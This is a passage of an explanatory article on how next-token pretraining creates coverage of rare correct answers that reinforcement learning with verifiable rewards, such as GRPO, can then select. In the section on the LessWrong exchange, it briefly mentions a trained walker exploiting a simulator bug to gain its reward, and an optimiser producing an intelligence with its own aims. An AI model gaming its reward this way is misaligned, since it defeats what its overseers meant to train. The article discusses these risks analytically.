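# How next-token pretraining shapes what reinforcement learning can select in language models

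## Two ways to train a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it in two ways. First, and usually for far longer, they adjust the network to predict existing text, most of it from the web. Later, the model writes its own answers, and developers score them and adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. The models that now solve competition mathematics problems and write working software were trained in both ways, and researchers disagree about which kind of training their reasoning comes from.

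### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. To produce text, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. For a text of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, it is

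$$p_\theta(w_1)\cdot p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdot p_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2)\cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Next-token prediction* adjusts them to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The measure of failure is the *cross-entropy loss*: for each token, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Take the sentence "Two plus two is four", count each word as one token, and suppose a half-trained model gives these (invented) probabilities:

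| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | plus | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Two plus | two | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Two plus two | is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Two plus two is | four | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The losses add up to 4.83, or 1.21 per token on average. The exponential of that average is the *perplexity*, here about 3.3, which means an average uncertainty equivalent to a choice among 3.3 equally likely tokens. Training computes the gradient of the loss to find the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces it fastest, then takes a small step that way. After the step, "four" has a slightly higher probability in that position, and since the probabilities sum to one, the rest of the vocabulary together has slightly less.

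The model gets a correction at every token, so the signal is *dense*, and nobody has to label anything because the text already contains the answers. The loss is calculated the same way whatever the text is about. Only the last row of the table has much to do with arithmetic, and it adds far less to the total loss than predicting "plus" after "Two" does.

A model with only this training is a *base model*, and it continues any text it is given, even a question. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which developers made by training the same base model further, also named Bush, but then gave his dates in office and stopped.

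### The stages after pretraining

*Mid-training* is further next-token training on selected data. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the term has no agreed definition and seems to come from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) counts any phase between general pretraining and post-training. Such a phase typically mixes extra code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text into general data, and uses fewer tokens than pretraining but more than fine-tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists handling longer inputs among its usual aims. The lack of a clear definition matters for the dispute over reasoning. Lambert counts mid-training as post-training, but it uses the pretraining loss, so a gain credited to "post-training" may come from next-token prediction.

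*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the same loss and changes the text again. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, so it learns to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, was trained on about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 on about a million.

In *preference-based fine-tuning*, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the marked pairs.

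*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the judgement with an automatic check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Programs are checked with unit tests. A reward based only on the end result is called an *outcome reward*, and it can give no credit for a mostly correct solution. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess puzzles and gave a reward of 1 only if every move matched the known solution, so a model that got only the last move wrong earned 0, just as it would for a wrong first move.

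Models trained this way typically write a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps before the answer. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues let each response run up to 8,192 tokens, and all the tokens in a response shared a single right-or-wrong mark. Researchers call this a *sparse* signal because next-token training on a text of that length would give more than eight thousand separate corrections.

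Developers do not always follow this order. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, went through SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then a large reinforcement learning run, then SFT again on about 800,000 samples, then a last round that mixed verifiable and preference rewards. Some researchers skip SFT and apply the reward directly to a base model. This makes it easier to tell what the reward adds, because none of the improvement can come from SFT's worked examples.

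### One update from a reward

When developers train a model with rewards they call it a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over the responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. They want to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, but nobody can list every possible response and add up the rewards. A piece of calculus gets round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

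$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model itself produces, and a handful of samples can estimate it. One *policy-gradient* update then goes like this:

1. Take a prompt and sample several complete responses, or *rollouts*, from the current model.
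2. Score each rollout with the check or the reward model.
3. For every token in a rollout, compute the change in weights that would make that token more likely, and multiply it by the rollout's score.
4. Average these changes over the rollouts and take a small step. Then sample fresh rollouts from the changed model and start again.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the simplest version of training reinforces every token of a correct rollout equally, including any mistake the model made and later corrected. Incorrect rollouts with a reward of 0 contribute nothing to the gradient. To use them, and to reduce the noise from having few samples, developers subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each rollout's reward. Training then makes rollouts above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Lambert explains that this doesn't change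 the expected gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored.

The two kinds of training are closely related. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes SFT and reinforcement learning as one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies the log-probability gradient of each token. In SFT, the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from a dataset. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on the reward and the text comes from the model. Most of the dispute about reasoning stems from this difference in the source of the text. Next-token training can raise the probability of a solution the model would never have written, while reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model did write. Rewarding one response still changes the probabilities of others, because they all depend on the same weights.

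*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm behind much of current RLVR, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from an extra network, often as large as the model, that predicts how well each unfinished response will turn out. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one with the group average:

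$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The *advantage* $A_i$ is the score that multiplies every token of rollout $i$. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. With 64 rollouts, the number *DeepSeekMath* sampled per question, a single success would get +7.9 and each of the 63 failures about −0.13. A rare success therefore gets a large advantage, but only if it is sampled. If all the rollouts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. *RePO* (2025) points out this weakness for tasks that are far too hard or too easy.

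GRPO keeps PPO's clip, which stops a token's probability from moving too far on one batch of rollouts, and its original form adds a *KL penalty* for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Developers still disagree about details. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always or almost never solves, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. *DAPO* (2025) points out that GRPO averages within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a long response carries less weight than a token in a short one.

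### Counting successes over many attempts

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the tenth try. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100 samples each and unit tests to pick out a working program.

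If each sample has a 2% chance of solving a problem, all 128 samples fail with probability $0.98^{128}$, about 0.075, so pass@128 is about 92%. One example problem in Chen and colleagues' paper had a success rate of 0.5% per sample, which gives a pass@128 of about 47%.

Such sums need the true success rate, and in practice researchers have only a finite pile of samples. Plugging the observed rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Consider a problem the model solves half the time, where the true pass@2 is 75%. Someone who draws two samples and plugs in the observed rate will get 0%, 75% or 100% depending on luck, and 62.5% on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

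$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized selections from the $n$ samples that contain no correct response. In the two-sample example it gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which averages to the right 75%.

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off on a single estimate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives two conditions for using the estimator: the samples must be independent, and $n$ must be reasonably large relative to $k$. With $n = 200$ and $k = 128$, two correct samples give an estimate of 87% and four give 98%, so two lucky samples can raise the estimate by eleven points.

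A benchmark average can also mislead because it doesn't show how success rates vary across problems. A model with a pass@1 of 2% might have a 2% chance on every problem, and then its pass@128 is 92%. Or it might always solve one problem in fifty and never solve the rest, and then its pass@128 is still 2%. Reward training would have correct answers to reinforce on far more problems in the first case.

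This is why pass@k at large $k$ became the standard way to measure what a model *can* do, as opposed to what it usually does. Yue and colleagues use it this way, but because a model may reach the right answer in mathematics through wrong reasoning, they also read some of the successful chains of thought by hand. They also caution that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution given an astronomical number of samples. The useful notion is *coverage*, the probability a model gives to good responses, judged against a realistic sampling budget.

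### Prediction or reward?

Advanced reasoning could come mainly from prediction or mainly from reward. If it comes from prediction, a base model can already produce correct solutions and the reward only makes them more frequent, which is *amplification*. The reward-trained model's advantage should then be large at pass@1 and shrink as $k$ grows, until the base model catches up. If it comes from reward, the trained model should solve problems on which the base model fails at any practical $k$, perhaps by combining skills it previously had only in isolation, which is *composition*, and longer training should keep adding such problems. According to Shen and colleagues, the first case would favour putting more computing power into pretraining, and the second would favour putting more into reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, did without pretraining and reached superhuman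 play from self-play, with no human games to imitate. Shen and colleagues consider that route impractical for language models so far, because a randomly initialised network faces an enormous number of possible responses and almost never earns a reward. Reinforcement learning on language therefore starts from a pretrained model, and they ask how good that model has to be.

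## How next-token prediction puts rare correct answers within reach

No one checks during pretraining whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Models still get better at writing proofs and programs, because people with those skills wrote much of the training text, and predicting their next line well takes some of the same skill.

In a short proof that the square of an even number is even, the writer sets $n = 2k$, so that $n^2 = 4k^2 = 2(\dots)$, and the next tokens are $2k^2$. A network that has learned only what algebra looks like will spread its probability over many short expressions. It might give the correct one 5%, for a loss of 3.0, while a network that can halve $4k^2$ might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.1. The gradient favours any change to the weights that makes the right expression more likely. Over millions of such lines, changes that let the network do some of the algebra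 help more often than changes that suit a single line. Similarly, the last line of a function in a program depends on what the loop above it computed, so a network that keeps track of the variables will predict that line better.

Predicting a proof takes only some of the skill needed to find it, because a published proof leaves out the dead ends and a network can often predict a famous one from memory. The same loss also trains the model to predict the many wrong answers on the web. Given a hard problem, a base model therefore produces roughly the range of things people might write after it, and correct solutions may be a small part of that range. Later training can use a solution that turns up once in fifty samples, but one that turns up once in a trillion is too rare to use.

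The logarithm in the loss helps here. If a solution occurs in the training text and the model gave it a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. At one in a trillion it is 27.6. It pays to give at least a little probability to everything that occurs in the data, even things that occur rarely. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turned this intuition into theorems. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the Codex paper.)

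### The coverage profile

Write $\pi_D$ for the distribution that the training data come from and $\hat\pi$ for the trained model. The *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim \pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

If we draw a prompt and a response from the data, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability that the response is at least $N$ times likelier under the data distribution than under the model. Despite its name, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ measures what the model misses, so a low value means good coverage.

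Here is an invented case with one prompt and three responses:

| Response | Probability in the data | Probability under the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.095 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 500 |

The model gives the remaining 0.5% to responses that never occur in the data. $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ is 40%, because B and C both have ratios above 2. $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ is 10%, from C alone, and $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is zero. Someone who can draw only ten samples is missing C, but with a thousand samples almost nothing is missing.

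The *KL divergence* from the data to the model is the average of the logarithm of the ratio, weighted by the data column, and is 0.72 in the table. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data, so lowering one lowers the other. Both are averages, whereas the coverage profile gives the whole distribution of the ratios and so shows how bad the worst misses are.

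### What best-of-N sampling needs

The simplest way to exploit a rare correct answer is *best-of-N*, which samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, its success rate equals pass@N.

If a model gives a response at least $1/M$ of the probability that a reference policy good at the task gives it, $M$ samples from the model are about as likely to include that response as one sample from the reference. Chen and colleagues show that good coverage is sufficient for best-of-N to come close to the reference's average reward. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ against the reference is at most one half and $N \ge 2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the shortfall is at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that takes 922 samples.

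Coverage is also necessary in the worst case. Suppose that, for any model and any $N \geq 2$, the reward accepts exactly those responses that the model underweights by a factor of at least $2N$ relative to the reference. Each sample from the model succeeds with at most $1/(2N)$ of the reference's probability, so $N$ samples succeed at most half as often as one sample from the reference. The shortfall is at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Any gap in coverage therefore hurts on some task, though not necessarily one a developer cares about. In mathematics, many derivations lead to the same number, and a checker that reads only the final number accepts all of them. For such tasks, a weaker condition is enough: the model must cover the correct *answers*, by any derivation.

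### Why low loss is a poor guarantee

Since pretraining lowers the KL divergence, the obvious way to prove good coverage is to go through it. A response that the model underweights by a factor of $N$ adds at least $\log N$ to the average, so there can't be many such responses if the average is small. The exact result, for $N$ above $e$, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{D_{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

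Dividing $N$ by $e$ accounts for responses that are more likely under the model than in the data, which pull the average down. In the table above, the bound for $N = 500$ is 14%, and the true value is 10%.

The bound becomes useless for long responses. The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length even when the model predicts each token very well. If the divergence is 0.01 per token, it adds up to 1 over 100 tokens, and the bound guarantees that $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is below one half once $N$ reaches about 20. Over 8,192 tokens, the limit Yue and colleagues used, it adds up to 82, and the same guarantee requires $N$ to be about $10^{71}$.

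A tighter inequality would not fix the argument, because some pairs of distributions come very close to the bound. The growth in KL is also sometimes real. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with a single adjustable weight in which any method that uses $n$ training examples to pick a member of the family can, with probability at least a quarter, end up with a KL divergence of at least $H/(4n)$, where $H$ is the response length. If coverage of long responses were really this poor, RLVR on long chains of thought would be hopeless.

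### A coin with a rare side

Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is very large. In a simple example, one prompt has two possible responses, a common one and a rare one that occurs 1% of the time. Next-token prediction trains by maximum likelihood, which sets the model's probability for the rare response to its frequency in the training data.

With 100 training examples, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that the rare response never appears. The model then gives it zero probability, so the ratio for that response and the KL divergence are both infinite. But $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is only 1% for every $N$, because the response makes up 1% of the data distribution.

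With 1,000 examples, the rare response will turn up about ten times. There is a 93% chance that it turns up at least six times, in which case the model's probability for it is more than half the true one and $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ is zero. The *expected* KL divergence is still infinite, because there is a roughly 1 in 23,000 chance that all 1,000 examples miss the rare response.

So the rare response is either too rare to matter much to the total or common enough to appear in the data, and in both cases the missed share shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The example captures the main idea, although a real network would never output an exact zero and can transfer what it learns from one prompt to another. But if the rare response is the only correct one, a model that gives it zero probability will fail best-of-N however many samples we draw, even though its coverage of the data is 99%.

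### Coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* extends the coin's good behaviour to general models. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all distributions that the network could represent, and let $m(\alpha)$ be the number of representatives needed so that every member of $\Pi$ is within $\alpha$ of one of them in log-probability, on every response. This number measures how flexible the network is, at a resolution of $\alpha$. For $N$ of at least 8, the maximum-likelihood model trained on $n$ examples satisfies, with probability $1-\delta$ and up to constants,

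$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{F}{\log N} \;+\; \frac{\log m(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $c$ is a fixed constant, and $F$ is the usual error term for fitting a flexible model to finite data, the smallest value of $\varepsilon + \log m(\varepsilon)/n$ over all positive $\varepsilon$. The first term divides $F$ by $\log N$, so it shrinks as the sampling budget grows. A comparable bound on the KL divergence would have an extra factor, the logarithm of the worst ratio that any model in $\Pi$ could have. For the simple models that Chen and colleagues analyse, this factor grows in proportion to the response length. The second term corresponds to the missing 1% in the coin example. It lacks the $1/\log N$ factor, but it depends on flexibility only at a very coarse resolution.

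The proof relies on the large log-likelihood penalty for giving a training response far too little probability. Each response that a candidate model underweights by a factor of 1,000 lowers its log-likelihood by 6.9 relative to the true distribution. If the candidate underweights 5% of 10,000 responses by that much, the deficit from those responses is about 3,450. The candidate can make this up only by fitting chance patterns in the other responses, and the first term limits how much it can gain from them. Because the true distribution is one of the candidates and training picks the candidate with the highest likelihood, it won't pick a model with bad coverage. The argument doesn't require the chosen model's KL divergence to be small, which is how it avoids a bound that worsens with response length.

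"Generalises faster" means that coverage of unseen text becomes good with fewer training examples than cross-entropy needs. The number of examples can still depend on response length through the flexibility of $\Pi$. In models that compute each token's probability from fixed features with a few adjustable weights, it depends on length only logarithmically. With many weights, it depends on the amount of real uncertainty along the response. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain given what came before, and the text could go several ways at only a few of them. If every token were that uncertain, the number of examples needed would again grow with length.

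These results describe the exact best fit to the data, which nobody reaches when training a large network. Developers take small gradient steps and pass over most of the text about once. Chen and colleagues prove that the dependence on length returns when the same fixed-feature models are trained with plain gradient steps, because some prompts produce huge gradients on long responses and force a learning rate that is too small for the rest. Rescaling each batch's gradient to a similar size removes the problem. They suggest that Adam, a standard optimiser, may get the same benefit because it does a similar rescaling weight by weight, though they call this somewhat speculative.

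### When lower loss made sampling worse

They also trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. The prompt lists a graph's connections, a start and a target, and the response is a path from the start to the target. Between them are eight layers of four nodes each. In six layers, only one node leads onwards. In the other two, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered node both do, so there are four valid paths, but the training data show only one of them for each graph. In 90% of the graphs, that path takes the odd-numbered node if the layer number is odd and the even-numbered node if it is even. In the other 10%, it does the opposite. Which rule applies depends on a calculation over half of the graph's nodes that proved too hard for the network to learn at this stage.

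The network had already learned from a broader and more even mixture of graphs. During 50,000 further steps of next-token training on the 90/10 mixture, the KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage improved only until the middle of the run and then got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$, where a checkpoint with a lower KL divergence could have a *lower* pass@N.

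The arithmetic for an idealised version is simple. Suppose the network can't tell which rule applies, so it gives the majority rule's path a probability $q$ on every graph and the minority rule's path the rest:

| | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy per path | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_5$ | 0% | 10% |

Training moves $q$ towards 0.9 because cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the proportions in the data. For drawing eight samples, $q = 0.5$ would be better.

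Developers can't choose a checkpoint by computing its coverage, because the formula contains the unknown $\pi_D$. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares each checkpoint with every other one and measures how often the other checkpoint makes a held-out response at least $N$ times likelier. A checkpoint's score is the highest of these frequencies, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score. In the graph task, this picked checkpoints with better pass@N than choosing by loss did.

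A second experiment varied the number of layers between start and target from 8 to 24. About 94% of the graphs were easy, and another 5% were hard because they followed a rule the network could not learn with the data it had. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the path length, while coverage hardly changed. Guessing at every fork on the hard graphs worsens the KL divergence with each added fork, but those graphs never make up more than 5% of the data.

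### Where the assumptions could fail

Next-token training produces good coverage in the theorem but damages it in the first graph experiment. The results differ because the theorem holds only if the network can represent the data distribution exactly. In the graph task the network effectively couldn't, so it was bound to get some graphs wrong, and after training those were the rare ones.

Real pretraining probably involves many such choices. Imagine two models (the numbers are invented). The first is slightly wrong everywhere, which adds 0.01 to its cross-entropy per response. The second is perfect on 99.9% of prompts, but on the remaining 0.1% it underweights half of all responses by a factor of 1,000. That adds about 3.1 on each of those rare prompts, or 0.003 on average, so the second model has the lower cross-entropy. But if the rare prompts are olympiad problems, the first is the better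 one to start reinforcement learning from. Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind with just two candidate models: however much data there is, maximum likelihood picks the one with worse coverage at least a quarter of the time. They also prove better guarantees for a restricted, convex class of models, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

The data must also contain good responses. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct and $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}$ is $\varepsilon$, then coverage of the correct responses can be as bad as $10\varepsilon$, because in the worst case every response the model misses is correct. If only one response in a thousand is correct, the multiplier is 1,000. A gap of 0.1% would then look negligible in any measure of overall fit, but it could contain every correct solution. This may be part of why developers add worked mathematics and code in mid-training,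 since raising the share of correct solutions makes the multiplier smaller.

The theorem also treats pretraining text as pairs of prompts and responses, and assumes that prompts have the same distribution after pretraining. Web pages don't come in such pairs, and few of them open with a competition problem, so coverage can be excellent on average over the whole web but poor on competition problems. Chen and colleagues say the mathematics can easily account for this mismatch with another factor for the difference between the two distributions. Estimating that factor for a real model is much harder.

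### From best-of-N to GRPO

Unlike best-of-N, which always samples from the same model, reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes with every update. Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to work are unknown.

Some algorithms learn very slowly even when the base model has good initial coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best possible response. Best-of-N solves this problem easily. The basic policy-gradient method, even with exact gradients, first drives the probability of the best response nearly to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to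 allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the drop in probability.

It is less clear how much this matters for RLVR. On a single prompt with a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward equals the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. The construction therefore needs partial credit. But with many prompts, the average reward could rise while the success rate on the hardest ones fell.

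Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong but repeatedly reset its reference to the latest version of the model. They prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets need a number of samples and steps that depends only polynomially on the base model's coverage. The proof assumes that the model's features are frozen, that training adjusts only one layer of weights, and that the reward is a linear function of the same features. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a related guarantee for a policy-gradient variant, under a different simplifying assumption. The number of steps this variant needs is inversely proportional to the base model's probability of the correct response. Nobody has proved anything similar for GRPO on a full transformer.

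For that case the evidence is experimental, and the most direct test changed coverage on purpose. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo-3 7B in two ways on the same data. One was standard SFT. The other skipped the examples whose loss had already fallen furthest since the start, so that training concentrated on responses the model still underweighted. The filter raised pass@16, their stand-in for coverage, on 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, and had mixed effects on pass@1. They then ran the same GRPO procedure from both versions. Here is one of the programming comparisons, on the benchmark MBPP+:

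| | Standard SFT | Filtered SFT |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before GRPO | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| pass@16 before GRPO | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| pass@1 after GRPO | 69.6% | 73.5% |

In all three programming comparisons, the filtered version started behind on single attempts and finished ahead. It also finished ahead in two mathematics comparisons. Across all five, the gain was between 1.2 and 3.9 points. This is good evidence that pass@16 measures something about a starting point that pass@1 doesn't, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the filter may have changed more than coverage. Two other results support this. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models without coverage of the target behaviour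 failed to learn it from a sparse reward.

All these experiments measure coverage by sampling, and sampling can't distinguish a very small probability from zero. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a problem with no correct response in 1,024 samples could still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 17% of groups of 64 rollouts would contain at least one success for GRPO to reinforce.

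## Why a distant reward fails in a large search space

In *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* (2024), Chris Leong asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether developers should try to reach a given level of ability with less reinforcement learning. A pseudonymous contributor, porby, replied with an informal argument about why a reward can't train a model that never earns it, comparing two ways to train a two-legged walker.

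### A mountain 15 kilometres away

In the first case, the walker gets a reward only if it climbs a mountain 15 km to the east. In the second, it gets a score at every moment of the climb, even for how it places its toes.

porby's first premise is that the mountain reward can't train anything by itself. An untrained walker falls over. It never reaches the summit by chance, so every attempt scores zero and the gradient is zero too. porby thinks this holds for any optimiser that could run on a realistic computer. The only exception is an imaginary machine that could test every possible policy and keep the best.

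In the second premise, porby argues that apparent counterexamples, where a sparse reward has produced impressive behaviour, had something else guiding the search, such as structure in the environment, extra rewards along the way or a good model of how the world works.

Third, even if the reward for reaching the summit did work on its own, nobody could predict the resulting behaviour, because every behaviour that reaches the summit earns the same reward. The walker might learn a normal gait, or it might exploit a bug in the physics simulator to launch itself across the map. Scoring the movement of every toe rules out most of these possibilities.

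porby concluded that reinforcement learning, as people can actually practise it, usually adds too little of this unpredictability to justify a ban. The rewards that would leave the most room for strange solutions are also the ones that are too sparse to train on.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned the second premise. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans ahead with a model of its environment. Byrnes regards such systems as a central kind of reinforcement learning, and asked whether porby was excluding them by definition. porby replied that MuZero certainly counts as reinforcement learning, but that knowing this doesn't help much in predicting what training will produce. In porby's view, that depends on how much freedom the optimiser has, and the structure of a board game leaves it very little room to produce, for example, a general intelligence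 with its own aims.

Byrnes answered that this reassurance wouldn't extend to a system that learns an open-ended model of the world, including itself. He also wanted the first premise limited to current techniques, because someone might invent an automatic way to build world models or to break up any distant reward into nearer ones. porby replied that such inventions would themselves be guidance, and that the premise only concerns search without guidance. Byrnes then argued, and porby didn't dispute, that an optimiser can have enough structure to work and still enough freedom to surprise its designers. Nobody could work out MuZero's chess strategies from its source code, or predict nuclear weapons from the architecture of the human brain.

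The first premise still holds after this exchange, but it is close to true by definition if anything that makes training succeed counts as guidance. The third premise is weaker, because guidance can make training feasible without making the outcome predictable. How much guidance a task needs and where it comes from are still empirical questions. For language models, most of the guidance comes from pretraining, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference it makes.

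### How often a group of rollouts is useful

GRPO needs at least one success and one failure in a group. If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a mixed group is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

For groups of 16:

| Success rate | Mixed groups | Rollouts per mixed group | Information per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly all | 16 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 81% | 20 | 0.47 bits |
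| 1% | 15% | 108 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 | 0.011 bits |
| 0.001% | 1 in 6,250 | about 100,000 | 0.0002 bits |

If a rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the last row means generating a billion tokens for each usable group. That group allows one small training step, after which the success rate is probably still tiny and finding another usable group again takes a very large number of tokens.

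Larger groups don't help much. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 rollouts contains both successes and failures 47% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of 16, but it uses four times as many rollouts. When the success rate $p$ is low, the first success takes about $1/p$ rollouts however a developer groups them.

The failures also provide little to learn from. A developer could use a different baseline, such as an average over many prompts, so that failed rollouts get a negative advantage even when a whole group fails. Training would then make those responses less likely, but if almost every alternative is also wrong, nearly all the probability they lose goes to other wrong responses.

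### Counting bits

The last column of the table is the *binary entropy* of the pass-or-fail mark:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average information that a pass/fail reward provides to someone who already knows the model's success rate peaks at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate it is much lower, because failure was already almost certain.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the next token can provide at most about 16 bits of information, or about 11 if the model already knows how common each token is. Once pretraining is well under way, the model can predict the next token from the preceding text well enough that it provides perhaps 3 bits. For reinforcement learning, Ord took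 rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens as typical of the first reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed a million tokens before the reward arrives. On these figures, a token of pretraining text provides at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of a reasoning rollout, and 3 million times as much as a token of an agent's rollout. If the success rate is 1%, both ratios are about twelve times larger.

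The number of bits alone makes it hard to explain why RLVR works. Ord warns that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Partial credit would raise the limit for rewards. Bits also differ in value. Much of the information in web text concerns things like the exact wording of a hasty comment, while information about success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Ord guesses that the shortage of bits limits breadth, so reinforcement learning would make models much better at whatever developers train them on but bring fewer unplanned gains elsewhere than pretraining did.

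A single success can also provide far more information than the average rollout. At a success rate of 1%, most rollouts provide almost none, but a success provides $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, which is enough to pick out a solution that the model already writes once in a hundred attempts. If that solution is 500 tokens long and each token takes 3 bits to specify, specifying it from scratch would take 1,500 bits. Pretraining has already supplied nearly all of them, so a few more can make a large difference. A model without those 1,500 bits would succeed with a probability of about $2^{-1500}$. A success would then provide all 1,500 bits, but it would practically never happen.

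### Many responses or many weights

People often blame the failure of distant rewards on a "high-dimensional" search space. The term can mean either that there are very many possible responses or that the network has very many weights, and these cause problems for different methods.

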